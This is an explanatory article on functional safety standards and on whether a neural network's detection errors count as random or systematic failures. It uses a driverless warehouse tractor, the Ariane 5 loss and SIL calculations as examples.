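# Systematic Failure Avoidance in Functional Safety and Machine Learning Development

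## Random failures, systematic failures and the safety lifecycle

Functional safety is the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on the correct operation of its protective control systems, such as a light curtain that stops a press or a valve that shuts when a tank overfills. The basic international standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published between 1998 and 2000 and revised in 2010. ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles, and other standards adapt it for other industries.

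All of these standards distinguish random hardware failures from systematic failures. Random hardware failures happen unpredictably, though their rate across a large number of parts is fairly steady. Systematic failures come from mistakes people make when they specify, design, build or run a system, and they recur whenever the same conditions return. Engineers can calculate how often hardware will break, but they rely mostly on disciplined procedure throughout the system's life to guard against systematic failures.

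### The terms

A safety function is an action that a control system must carry out to reach or keep a safe state. According to *Control systems*, guidance from the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the function may prevent a hazard from starting, or it may detect the hazard's onset and then end the event or limit its consequences. Everything the function needs to work, including utilities such as the power supply, counts as safety-related.

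The definitions of fault and failure go back to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), the final draft of the standard's part on terminology. A fault is an "abnormal condition" that may reduce or remove a unit's ability to perform a required function. A failure is the end of that ability. The 2010 edition, as quoted by the OPC Foundation, an industrial communications body, widened the definition of failure to include operation "in any way other than as required". The addition suits software, which often keeps running but gives a wrong answer. A fault, such as a design fault, can be present in a system for years without causing a failure. When a part fails, whatever contains it has a fault. For example, if a relay's contacts weld together, the relay has failed and the braking circuit that contains it has a fault.

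IEC defines a random hardware failure as one "occurring at a random time" that results from "one or more of the possible degradation mechanisms in the hardware". The ISO 26262 definition, quoted by GSEG, a group of safety engineers, is slightly different: the failure "can occur unpredictably during the lifetime of a hardware element" and "follows a probability distribution". Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety specialists, called IEC's definition incomplete and gave the example of a few stray photons flipping a bit in memory. No hardware has degraded in this case, but engineers want to treat the event as random, which they can do under the ISO wording.

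A systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in IEC's online vocabulary, carries the 2010 wording, which adds that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operational procedures, the documentation or something similar can remove the cause. Repair does not help, because the repaired system still contains the mistake. ISO 26262 defines the underlying fault similarly. According to eInfochips' *Automotive Functional Safety ISO26262 FAULTS and FAILURES*, the standard describes a fault whose failure appears "in a deterministic way" and which only process or design measures can prevent.

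### Why a relay has a failure rate and a requirement does not

Suppose a manufacturer runs 1,000 relays for 10,000 hours each and finds that five of them weld shut (the figures are invented). Five failures in ten million relay-hours give a failure rate λ of 5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. If λ stays constant, the chance that a given relay fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. If a technician tests the relay every T hours and replaces it if it has failed, an unnoticed failure lasts T/2 on average, so the relay is out of action for a fraction λT/2 of the time. With a yearly test, T is 8,760 hours and the fraction is about 0.0022. The relay would therefore be stuck on roughly one in 460 demands, which are the occasions when the safety function must act.

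The calculation works because there are many similar parts, they fail more or less independently, and the same physical causes produce failures in the test and in the field. None of these conditions holds for a wrong requirement. *What Went Wrong?*, a book of industrial accidents, describes an example in its chapter *Control*. A site relied on a water supply whose pressure was normally high enough for firefighting. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and staff brought in another supply. One day someone isolated the water supply in error, but the alarm did not sound because pressure remained trapped in the line. The alarm was specified to detect low pressure, but the designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

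A thousand of those alarms would show no failures on a test bench, yet all of them would stay silent behind a closed valve. An engineer could estimate how often valves are closed only after realising that a closed valve defeats the alarm, and would then change the requirement instead. IEC leaves systematic failures out of the statistics for more or less this reason, saying that the events behind them "cannot easily be predicted".

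Industries differ on where to draw the boundary between random and systematic failures. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, from the drilling industry, counts slips by tired or inattentive operators as random failures because their rate may be predictable. IEC, however, lists human error in operating hardware as a possible cause of systematic failure. The classification seems to depend as much on whether anyone can collect usable statistics as on the nature of the event.

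Software does not wear out, and all its faults are systematic, as Carrone (2016) states in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, a paper from the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California. If radiation corrupts the memory that holds a program, that is a hardware failure. Crashes may look random to users because the inputs that trigger them arrive irregularly, but the program does the same thing each time it receives the same input in the same state. According to the IEC, software cannot be maintained, only modified, because a fresh copy contains the same fault. Hardware can fail both randomly and systematically. For example, a circuit board may have both an ageing capacitor and a design mistake.

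### Safety integrity levels and systematic capability

The more risk a safety function has to reduce, the more dependable it must be. IEC 61508 expresses this requirement as a safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. Each level has two sets of limits, and which one applies depends on how often the function is needed. For functions needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown at a chemical plant, the standard limits the probability of failure on demand. For functions that are needed more often or that keep the machine safe continuously, it limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

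| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each band excludes its upper limit, so a low-demand function at SIL 2 must fail on fewer than one demand in a hundred. The limits cover only dangerous failures, not nuisances such as a vehicle braking unnecessarily. They apply to the whole function, from sensor to brake. The relay above, at 0.0022, would fit within SIL 2 on its own, but the sensor and the logic have to fit within the same limit. For a single safety-related system, IEC also lets nobody claim better than the lowest values in the table, 10⁻⁵ on demand or 10⁻⁹ an hour.

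Safety integrity, as IEC defines it, covers every cause of an unsafe failure, including software and electrical interference. However, engineers calculate only the contribution from random hardware failures, because the systematic part "cannot usually be quantified". A calculated figure of 0.0022 therefore excludes the chance that somebody specified the wrong thing.

The 2010 edition deals with the remainder through systematic capability, a rating from SC 1 to SC 4 of the confidence that an element's systematic integrity meets the corresponding SIL. Developers earn the rating by using the methods the standard lists for that level, not by measuring failures. The methods cover specification, design, coding and testing, and the requirements become stricter at higher levels. The lowest rating among the elements generally limits the SIL of the whole function, so a computer with excellent hardware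 reliability figures but SC 1 software supports a claim of only SIL 1.

The SIL determines how rigorous the development must be, and developers must then claim that they reached that SIL. Carrone points out that they may be unable to prove this claim if nobody can derive a trustworthy failure rate for software. They can prove that they followed the methods, but the inference from good methods to few dangerous failures rests on experience and judgement, and its strength depends on how well the methods suit what is being developed.

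### The safety lifecycle

The methods belong to phases of the safety lifecycle, which runs from the first concept of a system until nobody can use it any longer. IEC 61508 defines sixteen phases in three broad groups: analysis, realisation and operation. Two strategies apply throughout the lifecycle. Fault avoidance means keeping faults out during development, or finding and removing them before release. Fault control means building measures into the running system that keep a remaining fault from doing harm. The water alarm shows what each phase contributes.

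Hazard analysis comes first. The team asks what could hurt someone, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how far the risk must be reduced. At the water site, the hazard is a fire with no water to fight it, and the analysis produces a safety function with a SIL. The specification then states exactly what the function must do and how dependably. The alarm went wrong at this stage, because the specification required it to "sound when pressure is low" instead of "warn when the supply cannot deliver". During design, the team chooses the sensors, the logic and the degree of duplication. During implementation, it turns the design into circuits and code.

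Reviewers and testers carry out verification in each phase by checking that the phase's output meets the requirements set for it. Validation examines the system as a whole. IEC defines validation in terms of a "specific intended use", but a note to the definition explains it as showing that the system satisfies its safety requirements specification. Testers working from the written specification would not have caught the silent alarm, because they would have lowered the pressure, heard the alarm sound as specified and passed the system. A wrong requirement can pass every later check because the system is being checked against that requirement.

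The operation phase includes maintenance and periodic proof tests, which reveal worn parts. Modification is a separate phase. Before changing a component, engineers must carry out an impact analysis to establish how the change will affect the rest of the system. They then return to the earliest phase that the change affects.

All of that is fault avoidance. Fault control is added at the design stage and operates while the system is in service. A position switch on the isolating valve, wired to the same alarm, would have warned the staff even though the specification had overlooked trapped pressure. Such measures matter because avoidance is never complete, but they depend on someone guessing roughly where the remaining faults may lie.

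Engineers usually quote HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet on why control systems fail, for figures on how often mistakes in each phase lead to accidents. It covers 34 incidents. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the breakdown by primary cause: inadequate specification 44 per cent, changes after commissioning 20, design and implementation 15, operation and maintenance 15, and installation and commissioning 6. These percentages correspond to 15, 7, 5, 5 and 2 incidents. The phases before installation, specification and then design and implementation, together account for 20 incidents, or about three-fifths.

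Every phase accounts for some of the incidents, which is the best argument for a procedure that covers them all. The study supports little beyond that. The sample is so small that one incident more or less changes a phase's share by three percentage points. The cases were accidents that drew attention, not a random sample of control systems. The analysis also dates from the first edition of 1995, although HSE maintains that its findings still apply. Because the study sorts incidents by phase and has no separate category for parts that wore out, it cannot show how systematic failures compare in number with random ones.

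### Ariane 5 flight 501

Engineers usually guard against random failure by duplicating components. The loss of the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, shows how a design fault can defeat this protection. On 4 June 1996 the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the inquiry board's report (Lions, 1996), traced the cause to the inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's attitude and movement. The rocket had two of these systems with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running in parallel as a standby.

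The software came largely from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the unit before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could resume quickly after a late hold in the countdown. Ariane 5 had no use for this, but the project kept the routine for commonality. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, as Carrone describes, and a signed 16-bit integer cannot exceed 32,767. The number never came near that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

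The standby unit hit the limit first and shut down 36.7 seconds into the sequence. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. Its last output was diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the launcher apart.

Neither unit was physically faulty. The specification required the processor to stop after any such error, and Lions attributes this to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. The rule is sensible for random failures, because the healthy unit can take over when the broken one is switched off. If each of two units had a one in a thousand chance of breaking on a flight, independently of the other, both would break on one flight in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to a shared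 design fault, because whatever stops one unit also stops the other. Safety engineers call this a common cause failure, and exida's *Systematic failure*, a glossary entry from a certification company, notes that simple redundancy cannot prevent systematic failures.

After the accident, investigators ran the software on the ground with flight 501's trajectory and reproduced the whole chain of events. Such repeatability is characteristic of a systematic failure, and it means that a test could have found the fault before the flight. The project missed several chances to find it. Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might overflow, but they protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80 per cent and partly because they believed the other three had ample margin. The project partners agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification,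 so the equipment tests never used it. The large system simulations used software models instead of the real units.

Lions recommends fault avoidance, by including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and fault control, by having sensors keep sending their best estimate after an error instead of stopping. Fault control would have helped against mistakes nobody had yet found.

### How a neural network is made

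Programmers write ordinary software as instructions, whereas a neural network's behaviour comes essentially from data. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which developers set using examples. To build one that recognises people, they collect images, and annotators label each one, for instance with a box around every person. No line of code describes what a person looks like. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers mainly from aviation, rail and car companies, gives the general form. The training data are pairs of an input xᵢ and the desired answer uᵢ, and the network is a function h_θ, where θ stands for all the weights. A loss function measures the mismatch between the output h_θ(xᵢ) and the label uᵢ as a single number. During training, a program repeatedly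 adjusts the weights in small steps that tend to reduce the loss over the examples. In the kind of learning the white paper considers, training finishes before the system enters service and the weights then stay fixed, so the same image gives the same answer, barring variations in the hardware and the arithmetic.

### A vehicle that stops for people

The example used from here on is a driverless tow tractor that pulls trolleys through a warehouse. A neural network with fixed weights marks any person in each image from a forward-facing camera, and a short conventional program works out whether that person is in the vehicle's path. If so, the program opens a relay and the brakes come on. The safety function is to stop the vehicle before it reaches a person, and every person who steps into the path is a demand. Demands occur many times a day in a busy warehouse, so the hourly column of the SIL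 table applies. At ten demands an hour, the SIL 2 limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours allows fewer than one missed person in ten million.

Much of this vehicle fits the established scheme. The relay can weld shut, which is a random hardware failure whose rate its manufacturer can supply. The specification may cover people who stand and walk but omit those who kneel, in which case the vehicle has the same problem as the water alarm. A second computer running the same network would protect against a broken chip, but if both computers receive the same image, they will miss the same person, much as the twin units on Ariane 5 shut down together.

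Suppose, though, that the specification mentions kneeling people, the training images include plenty of them, and the code runs exactly as written, but the network still fails to mark a mechanic kneeling beside a trolley. Nothing has worn out, and nobody can identify a mistake. Engineers disagree about whether this failure is random or systematic.

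## Deciding what kind of failure a neural network's error is

If the tractor's developers record the missed mechanic as a systematic failure, they look for a cause, correct the data or the training, and show an assessor that they followed the methods for their SIL. The calculated failure figures don't change. If they record the miss as a random failure, they must estimate how often such misses happen, add the estimate to the figures for the relay and the computer, and keep the total below the SIL's limit. They may decide they have to do both.

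As Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, aircraft developers give hardware a quantitative safety objective, which is an upper limit on the average probability of a harmful event. They give conventional software only a development assurance level, which sets how rigorous the development process must be. Pai expects regulators to require both for components that contain a trained network. His example is a camera system that warns pilots when they approach a no-entry sign while taxiing. The safety assessment limits the failure probability of its network-based component to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.

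### The argument that the error is systematic

This argument starts from the network's fixed weights, which make it get the same image wrong every time, even on a new computer. Only changing the data, training or design removes the error, which matches the IEC's definition of a systematic failure. Pai agrees on this point, calling a fixed network's responses systematic whether they are right or wrong.

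*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the effects of faults in a network. Some faults are specific to networks, such as those in the arrangement of the neurons, the learning algorithm or the training set. These faults can only raise the rate of wrong outputs, and most failures of ordinary software are also wrong outputs. The paper therefore recommends keeping the existing failure analysis and adding fault-detection tools that suit machine learning.

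Kaiser, Griessl and colleagues (2022) disagree in *VEDLIoT*, a report on a European hardware project. They write that because deep learning is probabilistic, one can no longer assume that software has only systematic faults, and that nobody can guarantee a network will perform as intended. But nobody can guarantee that for a large conventional program either, and engineers still call its faults systematic. Delseny and colleagues likewise describe learning algorithms as fundamentally stochastic. That is true of training, which usually involves random choices, but those choices have already been made by the time the finished network is in the tractor.

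A more serious difficulty is that IEC defines a systematic failure by its link to a certain cause, and nobody can name the cause of the missed mechanic. Delseny and colleagues split a network's error into three parts that might help. Approximation error is the gap between the ideal function and the closest one that the chosen type of network can represent. Estimation error arises because the training set is only a sample of the possible inputs. Optimisation error arises because the training program may not find the best available weights. Each part results from something the developers chose, so the definition fits. But a developer who looks at the missed image cannot tell which part is responsible, and so cannot follow the usual routine of finding the mistake and correcting it.

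IEC 61508 leaves software out of the failure calculation on the assumption that good procedure makes software failures rare enough to neglect. Few people expect a network that interprets camera images to fail that rarely. If developers classify its misses as systematic and do nothing further, they may calculate the relay's failure rate precisely but omit the part of the vehicle that fails most often.

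### How a fixed fault can have a probability

It may seem that a network that always gives the same answer to the same image can have no failure probability. The chance element comes from the images. Pai defines the probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σₓ 1_f(x) · Pr(x)

Here Pr(x) is the probability that input x occurs in operation, and 1_f(x) is 1 if the network f gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. The developers fix 1_f when they release the network, while Pr depends on where the vehicle works. For the tractor, x should be a whole encounter with a person, that is, all the images from first sight to the last moment when braking can still help, because a single missed image may do no harm. The failure probability per demand is then the total probability of the encounters that the released network gets wrong.

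Suppose the network misses everyone who kneels beside a trolley and nobody else (all figures are invented). In one warehouse, one encounter in 500 is with a kneeling person, so the failure probability is 0.002 per demand. At ten demands an hour, the network misses someone every 50 hours on average. In another warehouse, mechanics repair trolleys in the aisles, and one encounter in 20 is with a kneeling person. The same network now has a failure probability of 0.05 per demand and, at the same demand rate, misses someone every two hours on average. A relay moved between the two buildings would keep roughly the same failure rate. The overflow fault on Ariane 5 also depended on where the software was used, with a probability close to zero on Ariane 4's trajectories and close to one on Ariane 5's.

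Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, bases an acceptance criterion on the same idea. The system must keep its safety guarantees for at least a set share of the inputs that meet the stated assumptions about the operating domain, again weighted by how often each input occurs. Burton also points out that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for something as complex as road traffic, so any failure rate is an approximation. Testers who divide the number of failures by the number of test images are treating every image as equally likely.

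IEC left systematic failures out of the statistics because the events that cause them are hard to predict, like the closed valve that silenced the water alarm. With a network, testers can collect a sample of encounters and count the misses without understanding any of them. This gives a numerical estimate where IEC assumed there would be none. But the count covers only the conditions in the sample, so a condition that nobody thought of and the sample missed stays hidden, as the closed valve did.

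### The argument for a share of the random-failure budget

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue that a neural network's errors should take up part of the limit on dangerous random hardware failures. Braband works for the railway supplier Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the inspection company TÜV Rheinland. They assume that most machine learning is statistical fitting, a more elaborate version of drawing a line through points. Values fitted to a sample carry the sample's random variation, so decisions based on them will sometimes be wrong. They read IEC 61508 as requiring a predictable system, in which developers make systematic failures negligible and keep random failures rare enough. A network is predictable only in the statistical sense, so they treat its errors as random failures.

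Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measured number X. For left objects X follows a normal distribution with mean m_L and standard deviation σ_L, and right objects have a normal distribution of their own. The system answers "left" if X is at most a threshold z and "right" otherwise. If calling a left object "right" is the dangerous error, its probability is

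α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. On the tractor, the left objects would be people and the right objects empty floor.

The system has to estimate m_L and σ_L from a sample, so its estimates may be wrong. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace each one with a pessimistic confidence bound, which has a probability γ of not being pessimistic enough. If either bound fails, the true error rate may be higher than α, so they assign the algorithm an error rate of α + 2γ.

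For a SIL 1 function that operates on demand, the limit on the probability of failure is 0.1. Braband and Schäbe give 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm, and divide the algorithm's share as follows:

0.05 = α + 2γ = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125

For example, suppose the system has learned from 101 left objects with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (again invented). If those values were exactly right, a threshold of 1.96 would give α = 0.025. With γ = 0.0125, the pessimistic mean is about 0.23 and the pessimistic standard deviation about 1.19, so the threshold has to rise to about 2.55. More right objects then fall below it and count as "left", which would cause unnecessary stops on the tractor.

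The sum combines two different kinds of quantity. An α of 0.025 means that the system misjudges about 25 in every thousand left objects. But a confidence bound either holds for this particular system or does not, and if it does not, every copy of the system has an error rate above the bound for as long as it runs. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that treating γ as a probability requires a Bayesian interpretation, in which probability expresses how strongly someone should believe something. The sum fairly describes an assessor's overall uncertainty, but it is not the steady rate of misses that a fleet's owner should expect to see.

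SIL 1 is also lenient. The tractor's SIL 2 limit is one missed person in ten million, and dividing it in the same proportions would leave α at 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, or one in forty million.

Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes the shape of the distributions is known. They list questions that developers of a real network must answer first, such as whether the training data are representative, how to detect outliers and whether the cost function is justified. Without good answers, they warn, the model may contain "systematic flaws". They consider even a two-dimensional sorting problem with an unknown model an open research challenge. Their budget therefore covers what remains after someone has dealt with the systematic faults, and it does not help find those faults.

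In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Trail of Bits, 2023), Khlaaf argues against borrowing techniques from hardware safety at all. Khlaaf's main example is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each part can fail and trace the consequences. The technique depends on parts having known functions and measured failure rates, and because engineers examine the parts one at a time, they miss failures that arise from the behaviour of the whole system. Software failures follow from the design, so Khlaaf concludes that measuring them as if they were random is technically infeasible and distracts engineers from the design problems that cause them.

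The charge of infeasibility only partly applies to Braband and Schäbe. They assign a probability to wrong answers, which testers can estimate from a sample without knowing failure rates for individual neurons. Khlaaf also calls the behaviour of machine learning models non-deterministic, which fits text generators that choose words at random better than it fits a detector with fixed weights. But the point about design problems stands, because testers cannot tell from a figure of 0.002 failures per demand that all the failures involve kneeling people.

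Engineers usually multiply random failure probabilities when they duplicate a component, and they may wrongly do the same with a neural network's figure in the failure budget. Two computers that run the same network on the same images fail together, as the Ariane 5 units did. Developers can add the network's figure to the total, but they can't reduce it because the computer is duplicated.

### Systematic faults with a number attached

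Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, accept that trained components fail systematically but still want to quantify those failures. Safety standards set numerical targets for the whole safety function, and systematic faults contribute to how often that function fails. Some of these faults will survive any development process, and with trained components the chance of this is high. The paper therefore proposes to forecast how often operation will activate the remaining faults and to include that probability in the safety argument.

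The example in the paper is a car that must stop at stop signs. A dangerous failure occurs when the recognition component reports that there is no sign, gives no warning of doubt, and is wrong. The target is a probability below 0.002. If p_test is an upper bound on the miss rate, estimated from representative test images, and p_out is the probability that the car is outside the conditions the component was built for, the probability of a dangerous failure is at most

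p_test × (1 − p_out) + p_out

The formula assumes that every answer outside those conditions is wrong, because nobody can test representatively there. The component was built for public streets in Germany, so driving in France or meeting a redesigned sign falls outside those conditions. Kläs and colleagues set p_out at 0.0005, which lowers the permitted p_test to about 0.0015. They then allow for mistakes in the test labels. If one label in a thousand is wrong, and each wrong label might hide a real miss, the limit falls to 0.0005, a quarter of the original 0.002. A monitor that reliably flags at least 30 per cent of the misses during driving would raise the limit to 0.0011.

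The calculation reveals problems that a plain test score hides, but some of its inputs are uncertain. Kläs and colleagues say that p_out usually cannot be derived from statistics alone and needs expert estimates. In this example, a quarter of the allowance depends on such an estimate.

Kläs and colleagues also keep a second argument alongside the numerical one, to show that developers avoided and removed faults as far as reasonably practicable. Careful construction and analysis support this second argument but are not counted in the calculation. This answers much of Khlaaf's complaint, since the number does not replace the search for design faults. They still disagree about fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures. Kläs and colleagues would derive the component's target from a fault tree, while Khlaaf counts fault trees among the hardware techniques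 that do not suit AI. A fault tree that treats "network misses a person" as a single event seems defensible, but Khlaaf's objection would apply to one that tried to continue inside the network.

### The argument for a separate category

The road vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 21448 to AI. Neither document applies to a warehouse tractor, but its developers can borrow the ideas.

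ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise when a system departs from its specified behaviour. As Burton notes, nobody can specify the correct output for every possible image, so missing the mechanic may not violate any written requirement. No part has broken and the program runs as written, but the function itself is inadequate, which ISO 21448 calls a functional insufficiency. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an analysis method for automated driving, distinguishes two forms. In an insufficiency of specification, the requirements are incomplete or wrong. In a performance insufficiency, an element does not perform well enough, such as an object detector with too low a detection rate. Either may stay hidden until a particular combination of circumstances, called a triggering condition, causes a hazardous output. For AI, ISO uses the term output insufficiency and lists it alongside systematic errors and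 random hardware errors.

Burton arranges these ideas as a chain of causes, which the mechanic example illustrates. The training data contain few people kneeling in poor light, so the network detects such shapes poorly. When the mechanic kneels in a dark aisle, the network does not detect a person. The conventional program that processes the network's output does not compensate, and the tractor drives on. Developers can intervene at several points, such as by collecting more images or by making the program react when a person detected in one image is missing from the next. Burton leaves faults in the computer and its software to IEC 61508 and ISO 26262.

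The new category may not contain anything new. IEC's definition of a systematic failure already covers a shortage of training images, because the shortage is a shortcoming of development and only a change to the data or the design removes it. UL, a testing and certification company, illustrates ISO/PAS 8800 with an animal species that is missing from the training data because the specification was inadequate. The model fails to detect the animal on the road, and UL calls this a specification insufficiency. An engineer trained on IEC 61508 would call it a systematic fault, which is also correct.

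The classification changes the work that follows. Someone who reports a systematic fault is expected to find the mistake, and the standard then assumes that good procedure has made such faults negligible. Someone who reports an insufficiency is expected to search for triggering conditions and compare the remaining risk with a quantitative acceptance criterion. The second response suits a network that misses a kneeling mechanic even though its training images included plenty of kneeling people, because there may be no mistake to find. It suits an ordinary mistake less well, because a team could describe a badly written labelling instruction as an output insufficiency, measure its effect and never correct the instruction.

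An error's category also depends on the error rate allowed for the AI component, which someone else has to supply. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers have already derived this rate from the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle. According to the paper, no such breakdown exists for level 3 cars, which drive themselves but hand control back to a person on request. The paper also finds that its statistical methods apply largely regardless of whether a component uses machine learning, which weakens the case for treating neural networks as special. ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 for revision since February 2026, so the document may change.

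The three arguments conflict less than they appear to. IEC defines a systematic failure by its cause and by what removes it, and under that definition nearly all of a fixed network's errors are systematic. Braband and Schäbe are right that the safety function needs a figure for those errors, but Kläs and colleagues show that providing one doesn't require calling the errors random. The insufficiency category is mainly useful for errors that no identifiable mistake explains.

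### Six cases

In each case below, the tractor's network fails to mark a person. The cases differ in what would remove the error and where an estimate of its probability would come from.

| Case | What removes the error | What its probability depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A flipped bit in a stored weight | Reloading the weights | How often memory bits flip, and how many flips matter |
| A repeated labelling mistake | New instructions, labels and training | How often the mislabelled kind of scene occurs |
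| A body pose missing from the data | A better specification, more data and retraining | How often people adopt the pose |
| A miss in one frame but not the next | A better camera or a more robust network | The noise, and how doubtful the image already was |
| Two training runs with different random seeds | Choosing or training another network | Which network the developers released, and where it works |
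| Fog that hides people completely | Another sensor, or no driving in fog | How often fog occurs |

Radiation or electrical interference can flip a stored bit, for example from 0 to 1. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) injected such faults into three image classifiers. The networks stored each weight as 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and 23 for the digits. The experiments concentrated on the sign and exponent because flips among the digits had no relevant effect. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, one flip in a weight turned a correct answer into a wrong one for 1.8 per cent of the images, and one flip in an intermediate result did so for 1.3 per cent. If flips strike all 32 bits equally often and those among the digits are harmless, the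 figure for weights falls to about 0.5 per cent.

Flips of the top exponent bit accounted for 99.8 per cent of the wrong answers that came from damaged weights. Weights are normally small numbers in which this bit is 0, and changing it to 1 multiplies the weight by about 3 × 10³⁸. The enormous values then spread through the network, which makes them easy to detect. Geissler and colleagues recorded the largest value that each protected layer produced in normal use, between 1 and 45 in ResNet-50, and added checks that reset anything larger. Almost every wrong answer was accompanied by out-of-range values. Error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit, but it needs extra hardware and typically cannot correct several flips at once.

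The circuits that do the arithmetic are vulnerable too. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) describes a neural network processor for satellites, which its designers tested by injecting 100,000 random faults into a simulation of the circuit. Most faults had no effect on the version without protection, but 6.5 to 7.6 per cent gave an incorrect result. When a fault in that version's control circuit had a visible effect, the processor usually produced a wrong answer rather than hanging. This is a problem for the tractor, because a watchdog timer would detect a computer that had stopped but not one that wrongly reported an empty aisle.

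Under all three views, a flipped bit is a random hardware failure, and engineers can estimate its rate by multiplying the memory's upset rate by the share of flips that matter. Repeatability alone is a poor test of whether a failure is systematic, because a network with a damaged weight is still deterministic and will make the same mistakes on the same images until someone reloads the weights. The failure counts as random because of how it began and because restoring the original contents fixes it.

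A repeated labelling mistake can cause a systematic failure. Suppose the instructions ask annotators to mark "pedestrians", and they leave out everyone sitting on a trolley. The network learns to ignore seated people. This failure has a definite cause, much like the requirement behind the water alarm. Anyone who treats it as random will probably also get the failure rate wrong, because the same annotators labelled the test images and ignoring a seated person counts as a correct answer. Kläs and colleagues allow for wrong labels and suggest estimating their number from disagreements between annotators. That works for scattered slips, but annotators who follow the same bad instruction agree with one another, so the estimate comes out close to zero.

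If the training data contain no kneeling people because nobody specified that pose, the resulting error is a specification insufficiency under ISO 21448 and a systematic fault in IEC's terms, like the UL animal example. The failure probability is the share of encounters in which the person is kneeling, as in the two warehouses above. Braband and Schäbe would regard the error as a failure to meet the requirement for representative training data, so their budget applies only after the data have been corrected. If the test images also lack kneeling people, the measured error rate will not include these failures.

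**A miss in one frame.** A person stands still, and the network detects them in one image and misses them in the next. The images look identical, but the camera's electronic noise has changed some of the pixels, so the network has received two different inputs. The noise is random, although the network always gives the same output for the same input. Of the errors that occur without hardware failure, this is the closest to what Braband and Schäbe have in mind. It still reveals a weakness in the network, because a little noise should not stop it from detecting a clearly visible person. Burton includes robustness to sensor noise among the properties that developers should specify.

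Combining several images greatly reduces the probability of failure when errors are independent between images. Pai's aircraft system, for example, uses 12 images to decide whether it has seen a sign. If noise made a network miss a person in one image in ten, independently each time, it would miss them in all 12 images once in 10¹² encounters. If it misses one person in ten because of their pose, it will probably miss that person in all 12 images, and the failure probability stays near one in ten. Developers therefore need to know which kind of error they have before they take credit for repeated images.

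Training usually begins with random weights and presents the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Suppose two runs differ only in the seed. One network misses the kneeling mechanic, while the other finds him but misses someone half hidden by a pallet. This supports Delseny and colleagues' description of learning as stochastic, because chance decided which people the tractor will miss. But that happened once, before release, so the fault is systematic in service. If the manufacturer installs the first network in a thousand tractors, all of them will miss the mechanic, whereas a thousand relays would wear out at different times. The developers can remove the fault by switching to the second network, which is a design change even though nobody has found a mistake, but the tractors will then have the second network's faults.

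Cold air enters through a loading door, and the aisle fills with fog so dense that images look the same whether or not a person is there. Pai's formula assumes that each image has one correct answer, but in the fog, identical images sometimes contain a person and sometimes do not. The failure probability therefore has to account for how often each image occurs with a person present, and no amount of training will lower that probability without causing false alarms.

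Braband and Schäbe's example models this situation. Their two distributions overlap, and for a value of X in the overlap, no rule based on X alone can be right every time. Their α measures that overlap, so the comparison with random failure is most convincing when the sensor has lost the information, and much less convincing for a missing pose or a bad label. Even so, a budget entry is a poor way to handle fog that occurs often. The developers chose to rely on a camera, and they can add a radar or make the tractor stop whenever it cannot see far enough, so an error that the network cannot avoid is still a fault in the vehicle's specification.

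## Choosing the standard and the level of rigour

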